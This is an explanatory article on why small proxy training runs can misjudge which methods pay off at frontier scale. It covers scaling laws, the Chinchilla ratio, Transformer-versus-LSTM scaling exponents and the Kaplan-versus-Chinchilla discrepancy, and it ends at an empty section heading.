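# Why small training experiments favor ideas that do not pay at frontier scale

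## How small training runs stand in for frontier ones

A proxy run is a small training run that AI researchers use to predict which option will work best in a much larger one. The options may be internal designs for the model, algorithms that adjust it during training, or selections of training text. Researchers test them on small models and use the winner at frontier scale, meaning the compute, model size and data of the largest current training runs. Sometimes the winner helps little at that scale, or an option that lost would have worked better.

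Developers test ideas in small training runs because frontier runs are so expensive. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) noted in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers can typically afford to train a very large model only once, so they have to settle its design beforehand. But experiments now account for more of the cost of developing a model than the final training run does, according to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) in *Small-Scale Experiments*.

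### What happens in a training run

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the function, which are random at the start of training. The computer applies the function to real text, compares the probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

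Loss is the average error of those predictions, and lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. A loss of 2.81 means the model gave the right token a probability of about 6% (as a geometric average), and a loss of 1.88 means about 15%.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it processes raw text. This loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and receives scores. Test scores are a less reliable guide in small models. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. They also cite work in which models with equal loss had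 equal abilities, as long as the training data stayed the same.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. For a dense model, which uses every parameter for every prediction, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 400 million parameters and 8 billion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10⁸) × (8 × 10⁹), or about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

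Hyperparameters are settings researchers choose before training starts. The learning rate sets how far each correction moves the parameters, the batch size sets how much text goes into one correction, and weight decay pulls the parameters steadily toward zero.

### Choosing between two ideas

In the simplest test, a researcher trains two small models that differ in one respect, using the same data and compute, and keeps the idea that gives the lower loss. The test is fair only if both models have good hyperparameters, since a learning rate that suits the old method may be a poor choice for the new one. Good hyperparameters are especially hard to find for small models. When Lourie and colleagues drew hyperparameters at random, 7.9% of the draws came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few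 settings on very small models may therefore pick an idea only because it happened to get better settings.

A better test measures the trend across several model sizes. Lourie and colleagues fitted their trends on models of 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them on models of 67 to 134 million, and reserved the 268 million size for the final test. Their smallest models train in under an hour on one GPU, so even a university group can search hundreds of settings.

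The idea that wins in small runs then needs hyperparameters for the large run, where tuning by trial and error takes too much compute. Researchers instead use hyperparameter transfer, which means tuning a small model and applying a rule to those values to set the large model's. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, stress that initialization, learning rate, weight decay and training length must change together as compute grows. If the transfer rule is bad, a good idea can fail at scale because its hyperparameters are poorly set.

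### The scaling law and the Chinchilla ratio

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as parameters, data or compute grow. The most widely used form is one that Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2020 and that Hoffmann and colleagues popularized:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss, the floor that the formula approaches as N and D grow without limit. Text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal model would make errors.
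- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^b the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text.
- A and B are constants that set the size of these two terms. The scaling exponents a and b set how fast the terms shrink.

Researchers obtain the five constants by training many models and fitting the formula to their losses, but the fitting can go wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and found that the original constants fitted them poorly, partly because the published values were rounded and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

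For a fixed compute budget C, the formula also gives the best split between model size and data. Since C is about 6ND, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative to zero gives aA/N^a = bB/D^b, so the best number of tokens per parameter changes with compute as C^((a−b)/(a+b)). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this ratio stays nearly constant when the two exponents are about equal. With the corrected constants, it falls from about 24 at 10¹⁹ FLOP to about 16 at 10²⁶. The original constants implied a ratio of about 70, which does not match the one Hoffmann and colleagues used.

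That ratio, about 20 training tokens per parameter, is the Chinchilla ratio, which replaced an earlier rule that favored larger models and less text. It is named after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test it. In one of their methods, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and noted which size reached the lowest loss. Extrapolated upward, the results implied that Gopher, an existing 280-billion-parameter model, was about four times too large for its compute. Chinchilla used the same compute for 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. The prediction from small runs was correct at almost 200 times the largest of the nine budgets, although only one pair of large models confirms it.

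The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text because smaller models are cheaper to run. "8x Chinchilla" means eight times as many tokens as the ratio prescribes.

The formula also assumes that fresh text is plentiful and that the model sees each piece once. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the formula has no term for overfitting, in which a model fits the details of a limited text and predicts new text worse. It is a poor guide to data-limited experiments, where fresh text is so scarce relative to model size that the researcher repeats text or the model overfits.

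### The distance between proxy and frontier runs

Hoffmann and colleagues projected the tokens and compute that models of various sizes would need at roughly the Chinchilla ratio. The table shows four of their projections, with losses calculated from the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss by the formula | Part above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
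| 400 million | 8.0 billion | 1.92 × 10¹⁹ | 2.81 | 0.99 |
| 10 billion | 205.1 billion | 1.23 × 10²² | 2.13 | 0.31 |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 5.76 × 10²³ | 1.97 | 0.16 |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 1.88 | 0.06 |

The first row is a typical proxy run, and the last is near frontier scale, with 6.6 million times the compute. The fitted data included few models above 16 billion parameters, so the losses in the last two rows are extrapolations.

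Laboratories usually keep their training compute secret, but in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese press report on remarks by the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, adds that these include some models that advanced the frontier. The largest models may have used more. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses ten million times the compute of a 10¹⁹ FLOP proxy run, and a frontier run with a tenth of that compute would still use a million times as much as the proxy.

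### What a small difference in loss is worth

Competing methods often differ in loss by a percent or two, which looks negligible, but successive commercial models can also differ by small amounts. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI published for its own models, measured on a fixed sample of its code. The loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

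Small differences in loss matter because loss falls so slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues cite estimates as low as 0.05 for the exponent α in the relation L ∝ C^(−α). At α = 0.05, C is proportional to L^(−20), so reducing loss by 2% takes 0.98^(−20), or about 1.5, times as much compute. A 2% error in loss from a badly chosen learning rate is therefore enough to create or conceal a 1.5-fold compute advantage.

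This relation leaves out the floor E, and near the floor the same percentage reduction in loss takes far more compute. Under the full formula, with the best split between parameters and data, only the part of the loss above the floor follows a power law in compute, with exponent ab/(a+b), here about 0.18. In the table's first row, a 2% reduction in total loss takes about 1.4 times the compute. In the last row, it would remove more than half of what remains above the floor and take more than 200 times the compute. That last figure is rough, because the standard error on E alone is 0.03, half of the remaining 0.06, but the gap between the rows makes a percentage of loss a poor unit for comparing results across scales.

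Compute-equivalent gain is the compute an old method needs to reach a given result, divided by the compute a new method needs to reach it. If the old method needs 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to reach a loss that the new one reaches with 2 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 1.5. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function of compute, because it may vary with scale. For example, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the Chinchilla ratio's gain over the earlier rule is 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 for models the size of PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters.

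A gain can also start below 1 and end above it. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.18) for an old method and as C^(−0.19) for a new one, and at 10¹⁹ FLOP this part is 10% higher for the new method. At that scale, the old method needs only 59% of the compute to match the new one, so the new method's gain is 0.59 and most researchers would drop it. The curves meet where (C/10¹⁹)^0.01 = 1.1, at about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. This is the crossover, the scale above which the method that was worse in small runs is better. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the new method's gain is 1.44.

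A researcher could in principle predict this, because the new method's deficit shrinks from about 13% to 10% of the loss above the floor between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. But that change is about 1% of the total loss, and imperfect tuning can easily hide it.

### Two kinds of error

Proxy runs can mislead researchers into accepting an idea that later fails, because its gain shrinks with scale or the large run becomes unstable. They can also lead researchers to reject an idea that would have helped at frontier scale, as in the example above.

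Wrongly accepting an idea is expensive, but the error tends to come to light, and laboratories that test at increasing sizes can catch it before the full run. Staged testing does much less to prevent them from wrongly rejecting an idea, because one that loses the first round is never tested in a larger model, where the mistake would have shown. Published failures at scale are therefore a poor guide to how often each error happens, since wrongly rejected ideas are mostly missing from the record.

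Several mechanisms produce these errors:

- When text is scarce relative to model size, methods that curb overfitting look valuable, and much of that value can disappear once fresh text is plentiful.
- In a test at a single size, a gain that stays constant with scale looks the same as one that grows.
- Badly set hyperparameters can reverse a ranking, either in the small runs or when researchers carry the settings up to a large one.
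- Some methods make training unstable only in large models or long runs.
- Some methods need a certain model capacity before they help, and do harm below it.
- Short runs favor methods that improve quickly at first, including some that level off early.

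## Why the Transformer's lead over LSTMs grew with compute

Two new ideas can give the same gain over an old method in a small training run but very different gains at frontier scale, because one saves a fixed share of compute and the other saves a share that grows with scale. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is the best-measured example of a growing share. Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers and small LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced after 2017. The Transformer's lead grew with compute, while most of the other improvements they tested seemed to give about the same gain at every size.

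### Constant gains and changed exponents

Suppose an old method's reducible loss (the part above the floor) falls with compute C as A × C^(−α). A new method with a constant compute-equivalent gain of k reaches the same loss with compute C that the old one reaches with kC. Its reducible loss is therefore A × (kC)^(−α), which is lower than the old method's by the same percentage at every scale. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the two reducible losses form parallel lines.

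Now suppose a new method has a larger exponent β, so that its reducible loss falls as B × C^(−β). The old method matches it at the compute C_old for which A × C_old^(−α) = B × C^(−β). Solving for C_old and dividing by C gives the gain:

C_old / C = (A/B)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

This gain grows as a power of compute. If β is 10% larger than α, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.1, or about 1.26. A test at one scale measures the gain at that scale but not β/α.

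### The experiment

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time, updating a fixed-size memory at each step. Learned filters called gates control what the memory retains and what is overwritten. A Transformer instead uses attention, which compares each token directly with the earlier tokens in a window of text and combines information from the most relevant ones. Attention needs more compute as the window lengthens, but the model does not have to fit everything into a fixed-size memory.

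Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on a public collection of web text. They gave each model 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla ratio, which ensured that no model stopped before its most efficient point. For each architecture, they then took the lowest loss that any model reached at each level of compute.

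They tuned learning rates separately for each architecture. At each of 11 sizes, they tried eight learning rates in short runs, estimated the best one, and fitted a rule for how the best rate changes with model size. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

Most of the LSTM's other settings came from Melis and colleagues, who had tuned LSTMs carefully in 2017. Their recipe included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to curb overfitting. Dropout suited the small datasets of the time, but Gundlach and colleagues removed it because, with plentiful web text, an LSTM reached a loss of 5.9 without it and 6.5 with it. They also used a single layer, because two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size and had a smaller exponent.

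After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted a power law in compute to each type of model:

| Model | Scaling exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | ±0.000 (rounded) |
| 2017-style Transformer | 0.089 | ±0.000 (rounded) |
| Single-layer LSTM | 0.067 | ±0.001 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss. Extrapolating to the compute of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a ratio of about 77. The fitted exponents give β/α − 1 = 0.39, so this ratio grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

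The Transformer reached a loss of 5.3 with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the compute of a 10¹⁹ FLOP proxy run. Even a test that small would have shown the Transformer ahead of the LSTM, but by much less than at larger scale.

### The smaller changes

Gundlach and colleagues also measured the effect of the individual changes that separate older training recipes from modern ones. They replaced one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

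| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main computation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The AdamW optimizer, which adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of SGD, which does not | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, two functions used inside each layer | 1.17 |
| A simpler rescaling method, RMSNorm, instead of layer normalization | 1.09 |
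| Newer schedules for lowering the learning rate during training | under 1.05 |

These gains do not multiply. The 2017-style Transformer reverses four of the changes at once, and multiplying their separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that components suit the models around them, much as a Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T. If so, removing one part from a modern recipe exaggerates how much that part contributed to progress. The measured figure is also uncertain, because comparing individual training curves instead of fitted lines raises it to 2.7.

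Together, all the changes they tested are worth less than 10x. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports larger runs that also support a small total. Its experiments compared public model recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, on ten fairly easy benchmarks at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of changes to the model recipe were worth 3.7x, compared with 12x for better training text. The article cautions that many gains may depend on scale, and that much research on models serves to keep large runs from failing, a benefit that small runs cannot show.

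The exponents of the two Transformers, 0.089 and 0.093, are much closer to each other than to the LSTM's 0.067. But by the formula above, even the small difference between them would nearly double the modern version's advantage over a millionfold increase in compute. A gain that looks constant in a small study may therefore grow enough to matter to a developer choosing between two ideas.

Mixture-of-experts models may be a larger exception. They contain many subnetworks but use only a few for each token, so they can have more parameters without a matching increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues did not train any, and assumed a constant gain of about 2x based on published comparisons. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organization Forethought, cites two later papers, one with a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOP and the other with a gain of 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP.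 The estimates differ, but in both papers the gain grows with compute.

### What this means for the 22,000x estimate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* used hundreds of published models to estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It assumed that efficiency grew exponentially at a steady rate, regardless of the size of the training run.

That assumption can make a single invention look like years of progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example in which Transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 levels of compute and 10N times as efficient at 2025 levels. If developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only built larger ones, the method would record a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, although nobody had improved them.

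Gundlach and colleagues combined their measured gains with estimates from other papers and the effect of a later correction to the balance between parameters and data. Extrapolated to 2023 compute, the total gain was 3,360x, most of it from the switch to Transformers and the correction. The remaining factor of about 6.5 could come from better data, better tokenization, or many small changes that they did not measure.

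Progress was much smaller at a fixed, modest amount of compute. Using figures from the paper's first version, Forethought puts the gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400x with compute growing as it did historically, but at only 155x if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of that 155x comes from replacing LSTMs. A researcher limited to small runs throughout those years would have found most later ideas disappointing.

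The total of 3,360x is very uncertain. The first version of the paper gave 6,930x, about twice as much. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x.

The 22,000x figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a coauthor of the original estimate, reports an objection from the researcher Parker Whitfill. He argues that the estimate's assumption that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any one time could make the growth rate as much as nine times too fast. But Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), using test scores from 179 models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found faster progress, which Epoch AI lists as 6x a year in their main estimate, against 3x in the earlier work. The rough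 agreement between 3,360x and 22,000x is therefore only weak evidence that growing gains explain the record.

### How strong is the evidence for a changed exponent?

The most obvious weakness is the long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and earlier for LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. The rate at which the lead grows might change in between. The narrow intervals on the exponents do not rule this out, because they measure only how closely the points fit a line within the tested range.

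Exponents also vary a good deal between studies of the same architecture. Gundlach and colleagues point out that their Transformer exponent agrees with the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found with the same tokenizer. Hoffmann and colleagues, however, found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different text. That difference is more than twice the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents. Only a comparison within one study, with the same text and the same tuning effort, can show that an architecture changed the exponent.

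The fitted exponent also depends on how the fit treats irreducible loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws (2026)* fitted six models from one family and found that leaving out the irreducible loss changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. This seems to be a minor problem for the LSTM comparison. Gundlach and colleagues tried irreducible losses from 1.6 to 2.2 and their exponents changed little, probably because their models' losses were far above that range.

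#### Was the LSTM too weak?

The same pattern could appear if the LSTMs were tuned less well at larger sizes. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, and that a thorough search at every size might have found better settings. Transformers have had years of research on scaling.

The training windows may also have favored the Transformer. Both models received sequences of 128 tokens, but the LSTM's errors were backpropagated through only 32 tokens at a time, a common way to save memory and time. This gives a model less opportunity to learn what to remember from further back. The shorter window might matter more at lower losses, where most of the improvement no longer comes from simple local patterns, though no experiment in the paper isolates its effect.

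xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, does much better. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters, with compute budgets between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. Throughout that range, xLSTM reached a lower loss than a standard Transformer for the same compute. Evidently, an architecture can use recurrence (a running memory) without scaling badly.

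But the result does not show that the older LSTM scales well, because xLSTM differs from it in design as well as tuning. Its redesigned memory can process a training sequence in parallel, and its memory layers alternate with feedforward layers like those in Transformers. Beck and colleagues also used much longer sequences, usually 8,192 tokens, at which attention requires a lot of compute. They attribute xLSTM's advantage to operations that use less compute, leaving more for a larger model. They trained both architectures with a recipe from earlier work on xLSTM, which may have helped xLSTM somewhat. Together, the two studies suggest that the 2017 LSTM scaled worse than the Transformer for reasons later designers could fix.

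#### Do architectures change exponents at all?

Most earlier work suggests that changing the architecture rarely changes the scaling exponent, which describes how quickly loss falls with scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and colleagues (2017), who found no difference between LSTMs and another recurrent design in how loss fell with data, and Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found little difference between several Transformer designs and a Transformer-LSTM hybrid. One exception is Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found that Transformers had a larger exponent than LSTMs in speech models.

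The usual explanation is that scaling exponents come from the text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language (2026)* predicts the data exponent from two measurable properties of language: how fast the next token becomes more predictable as context grows, and how fast the statistical connection between tokens fades with distance. The prediction matched the observed learning curves, and the estimates were consistent across architectures. *High-Dimensional Statistics (2026)*, a review, also says that fitted exponents seem to depend more on data than on architecture, but adds that current theory explains this only partly and does not yet cover attention.

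Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, make the strongest case against changed exponents, though they derive them from the workings of the model instead of the statistics of the text. They propose this formula:

L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

Here D is the number of training tokens, m the model's width, ℓ its number of layers and L₀ the irreducible loss. The power of 1/3 comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, because its corrections shrink as the predictions become more confident. The width term arises because a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another. The depth term arises because successive layers make similar corrections and average out each other's errors. With the best proportions of D, m and ℓ, reducible loss falls with compute C as C^(−1/6). Changes in architecture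 or data alter the constants c, and so the size of a gain, but not the exponents.

Liu and Gore fitted the formula to three families of models, all Transformers. Their evidence is consistent with the small differences between Transformer recipes, but it does not test whether LSTMs follow the same law. They also expect the formula to hold only for large, well-trained models. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093, well below 1/6, so on this theory their Transformers had not yet reached the range where the final slope appears. The difference between the Transformer and LSTM slopes could therefore also change at larger sizes.

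The theory also gives a reason to question the use of a single-layer LSTM. If LSTMs had a similar depth term, a single-layer LSTM would keep some extra loss however wide it became. Fitting both architectures with the same loss floor could then make the LSTM's higher floor look like a smaller exponent. When Gundlach and colleagues fitted the floor instead of fixing it, they got a value near 1.9 for the LSTM and both Transformers. This counts against the explanation, but a floor near 2 is hard to estimate from models with losses above 4.

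Even when two methods are found to have equal exponents, the gain from the better one can grow with compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum (2026)* describes a comparison of optimizers in which total loss fell with exponents of about 0.049 to 0.051, and treats the difference as a constant gain. If that spread in exponents were real, the better method's gain would grow by about 1.7 times over a millionfold increase in compute.

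The Transformer probably improved faster with compute than the LSTMs of its time, at least over the range tested. It is much less certain how much faster it improved, and over how wide a range of compute. For most other changes, a gain that stays constant as compute grows is still the better first guess.

### How a proxy run picks the wrong idea

The Transformer beat LSTMs even in tiny runs, so small experiments did not lead anyone to reject it. An idea that improves relative to its baseline as compute grows is more likely to be rejected if it starts slightly behind.

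Suppose a baseline has a reducible loss of (C/C₀)^(−0.05), where C₀ is the compute of the proxy run. Idea X lowers that loss by 2% at every scale, which at this exponent is equivalent to a constant 1.5x gain in compute. Idea Y has 2% more reducible loss than the baseline at C₀, but its loss falls faster with compute, with an exponent of −0.055.

| Compute | Baseline | Idea X | Idea Y | Gain from X | Gain from Y |
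|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₀ | 1.000 | 0.980 | 1.020 | 1.5x | 0.67x |
| 52 × C₀ | 0.820 | 0.804 | 0.820 | 1.5x | 1.0x |
| 3,000 × C₀ | 0.670 | 0.657 | 0.657 | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| 1,000,000 × C₀ | 0.501 | 0.491 | 0.477 | 1.5x | 2.7x |

In a proxy run at C₀, X ranks first and Y last. Y passes the baseline at about 52 times C₀ and passes X at about 3,000 times. At a million times C₀, a developer using X would need about 1.8 times as much compute to match Y.

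A second test at a moderately larger scale may not correct the mistake. At 100 times C₀, Y is slightly better than the baseline but still clearly worse than X, so a researcher who compares only the current scores would pick X again. But the trend favors Y, which has gone from trailing the baseline to slightly leading it, while X's lead has stayed at 2%.

### Small runs also found the Transformer

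Small experiments are still useful even though gains change with scale. The Transformer and mixture-of-experts models both emerged from experiments at around 10¹⁹ FLOP or less, the scale of a typical proxy run. Researchers could see at that scale that both were promising, and larger runs later confirmed and refined them. If a gain grows predictably with compute, a series of small runs can reveal the growth and justify a larger test, even for an idea that starts behind.

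However, these successes are a biased sample, because large advances are the easiest to notice and tend to help over a wide range of scales. The Transformer was already far ahead of the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and its exponent was almost 40% larger. Idea Y starts behind the baseline, and its exponent is only 10% larger.

Finding such an idea requires precise measurements. Suppose a researcher tests Y at C₀/100 and at C₀, and its reducible loss is 4.4% above X's in the smaller run and 2% above it in the larger one. These results correctly imply that Y will overtake X at about 3,000 times C₀. But if each comparison has an independent error of half a percent, the error in the slope alone could put the predicted crossover anywhere from about 450 to 100,000 times C₀. Testing more sizes and repeating runs would narrow the range, provided the researcher tunes both methods equally well at every size.

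Larger experiments make it easier to tell which methods will help at scale. Forethought argues that if a method's advantage grows with compute, it becomes hard to miss even when researchers implement the method badly, so a clumsy Transformer today would still beat an LSTM by a wide margin. Larger experiments also help researchers catch ideas that only seemed promising at small scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small runs and then disappoint in large ones.

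## How untuned small runs misled Kaplan's scaling law

Small training runs can also mislead researchers about how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues concluded from small models that parameters should grow much faster than data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally. Other researchers have since traced the difference to choices that distort results far more for small models than for large ones, including hyperparameters that were not tuned for small models.

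### Two rules for spending compute

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. In their results, the best number of parameters grew with compute C as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model would therefore be 5.4 times as large but trained on only 1.9 times as much text. They advised developers to train very large models on relatively little text and to stop long before the loss leveled off.

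That advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024). *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They found that parameters and tokens should both grow as C^0.50, so with ten times the compute, each should be 3.2 times as large. Chinchilla, the model they built by this rule, outperformed both Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG.

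The table compares the two rules at four budgets. It uses Gundlach and colleagues' form of the 2020 rule, and the other figures are calculated with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants. These calculations ignore differences in how the two studies counted parameters and compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | 2020 rule | Chinchilla formula | Compute-equivalent gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 270 million parameters, 6.2 billion tokens | 260 million parameters, 6.4 billion tokens | 1.0 |
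| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion parameters, 43 billion tokens | 10 billion parameters, 210 billion tokens | 2.3 |
| 5.76 × 10²³ (Gopher's budget) | 800 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens | 72 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens | 6.5 |
| 10²⁶ | 34 trillion parameters, 480 billion tokens | 1 trillion parameters, 16 trillion tokens | 39 |

The two rules lead to almost the same model at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a developer who compared them in a typical proxy run would have found no difference. At Gopher's budget, the model sizes they recommend differ by a factor of 11, as do the amounts of training text.

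Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from switching at 3.7x at the 2023 compute level, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Their figure is higher than the table's 2.3x because they used the original Chinchilla constants instead of the corrected ones.

The gain grows with compute because the 2020 rule trains large models on too little text. Tokens grow only as C^0.27, so the loss from limited data falls slowly, as C^(−0.076) with the constants of Gundlach and colleagues. With the best split, the whole reducible loss falls as C^(−0.154). Once the loss from limited data dominates, the gain grows as C^(1 − 0.076/0.154), or about C^0.51, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 3.2.

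But developers did not follow the 2020 rule exactly. *EfficientLLM* (2025) reports that Gopher had 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens. By the corrected formula, that split wasted about half of Gopher's compute, whereas following the rule exactly would have wasted about 85%. The 3.7x estimate assumes that developers followed the rule exactly, so it probably overstates what they gained in practice.

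### Parameters and operations left out of the count

Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected its flaws one at a time. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs on two web text datasets. The table gives their results for one dataset, and the other gave similar exponents.

| Training setup | Exponent for parameters | Best tokens per parameter |
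|---|---|---|
| Settings close to those of 2020 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer included in the count | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning rate lowered over the course of each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned for each model size, learning rate not lowered | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

With the 2020 settings, runs with the smallest compute budgets seemed to need more than a thousand tokens per parameter and those with the largest only eight, so larger models appeared to need relatively little text.

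The first correction concerns two parts of the model that grow with its vocabulary. The embedding is a table that turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and the output layer turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each part has about 50,000 parameters per unit of the model's width (the length of those vectors). Looking up a token in the embedding takes almost no compute, but the output layer uses all its parameters for every prediction.

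Kaplan and colleagues excluded embedding parameters from model size because models of different depths then followed a single trend. They also left out the output layer's compute, perhaps because that layer shared its parameters with the embedding.

Both parts grow in proportion to the width, while the rest of the model grows roughly with the cube of the width if depth increases at the same rate. They therefore make up most of a very small model but very little of a large one. The output layer accounts for about 93% of the compute per token in the smallest model that Lourie and colleagues trained, which is 64 units wide, and 19% in their largest, which is 1,024 units wide. Leaving out the output layer makes small models look much smaller than they are and seem to use much less compute than they do, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

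In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) estimated from the models that Hoffmann and colleagues used that a model with N parameters outside the embedding has N + 47,491 × N^(1/3) parameters in total. The total is 5.7 million when N is 1 million and 1.05 billion when N is 1 billion, so a thousandfold increase in N increases the total only 182-fold.

They then used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models in the size range of the 2020 study. When they counted only non-embedding parameters, the exponent was 0.78 with the corrected constants and 0.74 with the original ones. The same constants give 0.51 and 0.46 for total parameters. They found the same effect in real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, where the exponent was 0.49 for total parameters and 0.74 for non-embedding parameters.

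Pearce and Song attribute nearly all of the error to counting, while Porian and colleagues found that counting explained less than half of it. Kaplan and colleagues first measured an exponent of 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size. One reason for the difference is that Pearce and Song set out to explain the 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from the 0.88.

### A warmup too long for small models

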